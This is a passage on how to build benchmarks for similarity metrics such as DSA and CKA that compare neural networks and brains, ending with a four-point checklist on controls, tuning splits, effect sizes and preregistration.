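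*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) also deals with scores that are not independent, in its tables of scores between layers. Neighbouring layers of a Transformer pass much of their activity on unchanged, but an ordinary t-test would treat every cell of the table as independent. The study therefore resampled blocks of cells rather than single cells.

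A benchmark that compares too few metrics leaves it unclear why one did best. Guilhot and colleagues compared DSA, which uses the order of states, with two metrics that ignore it. DSA's success could be due to its delays, its fitted matrix, its whitening step or simply its use of time. The software package that accompanies *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* collects about 100 similarity measures, including at least 12 versions of CKA. A benchmark of dynamics doesn't need to test all of them, but it should include several metrics that use time in different ways. Benchmark makers can help by releasing their trained networks. Khandaita and Gerken could compare their own metric with 24 others on ReSi because its networks and code were public.

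### A checklist for a new benchmark

1. Include positive and negative controls for every notion of sameness under test. For conjugacy, a positive control could be a network and a copy with relabelled states, recorded from different starting points. A negative control could be two systems with the same average path but different attractors. Add a damaged metric as well, to check that the benchmark can detect a bad one.

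2. Tune every metric on systems that play no part in the final test, and give each metric the same number of attempts. This includes choices that are easy to overlook, such as the version of CKA or the number of dimensions kept for Procrustes. Noise samples from one attractor should all go into the tuning set or all into the test set, because otherwise the metric has already had the benefit of tuning on that attractor.

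3. Report the difference between metrics as an effect size with its uncertainty. Resample whole networks or attractors, and resample the inputs too if the conclusion should hold for new inputs. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes a two-factor bootstrap for comparing models across both subjects and conditions, and confirmed that it works in simulations where the correct model was known. To claim that one metric beats every other, each of the separate comparisons has to be significant.

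4. Write down the expected order or curve, the pass mark and the measure of separation before running any metric. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that a simple measure of bias would show in which languages discarding short vowels changed the comparison most. They expected the largest change in Russian, but it came fourth of fifteen, and the correlation between bias and change was only 0.12. Because they had registered the prediction, readers can tell that it failed.
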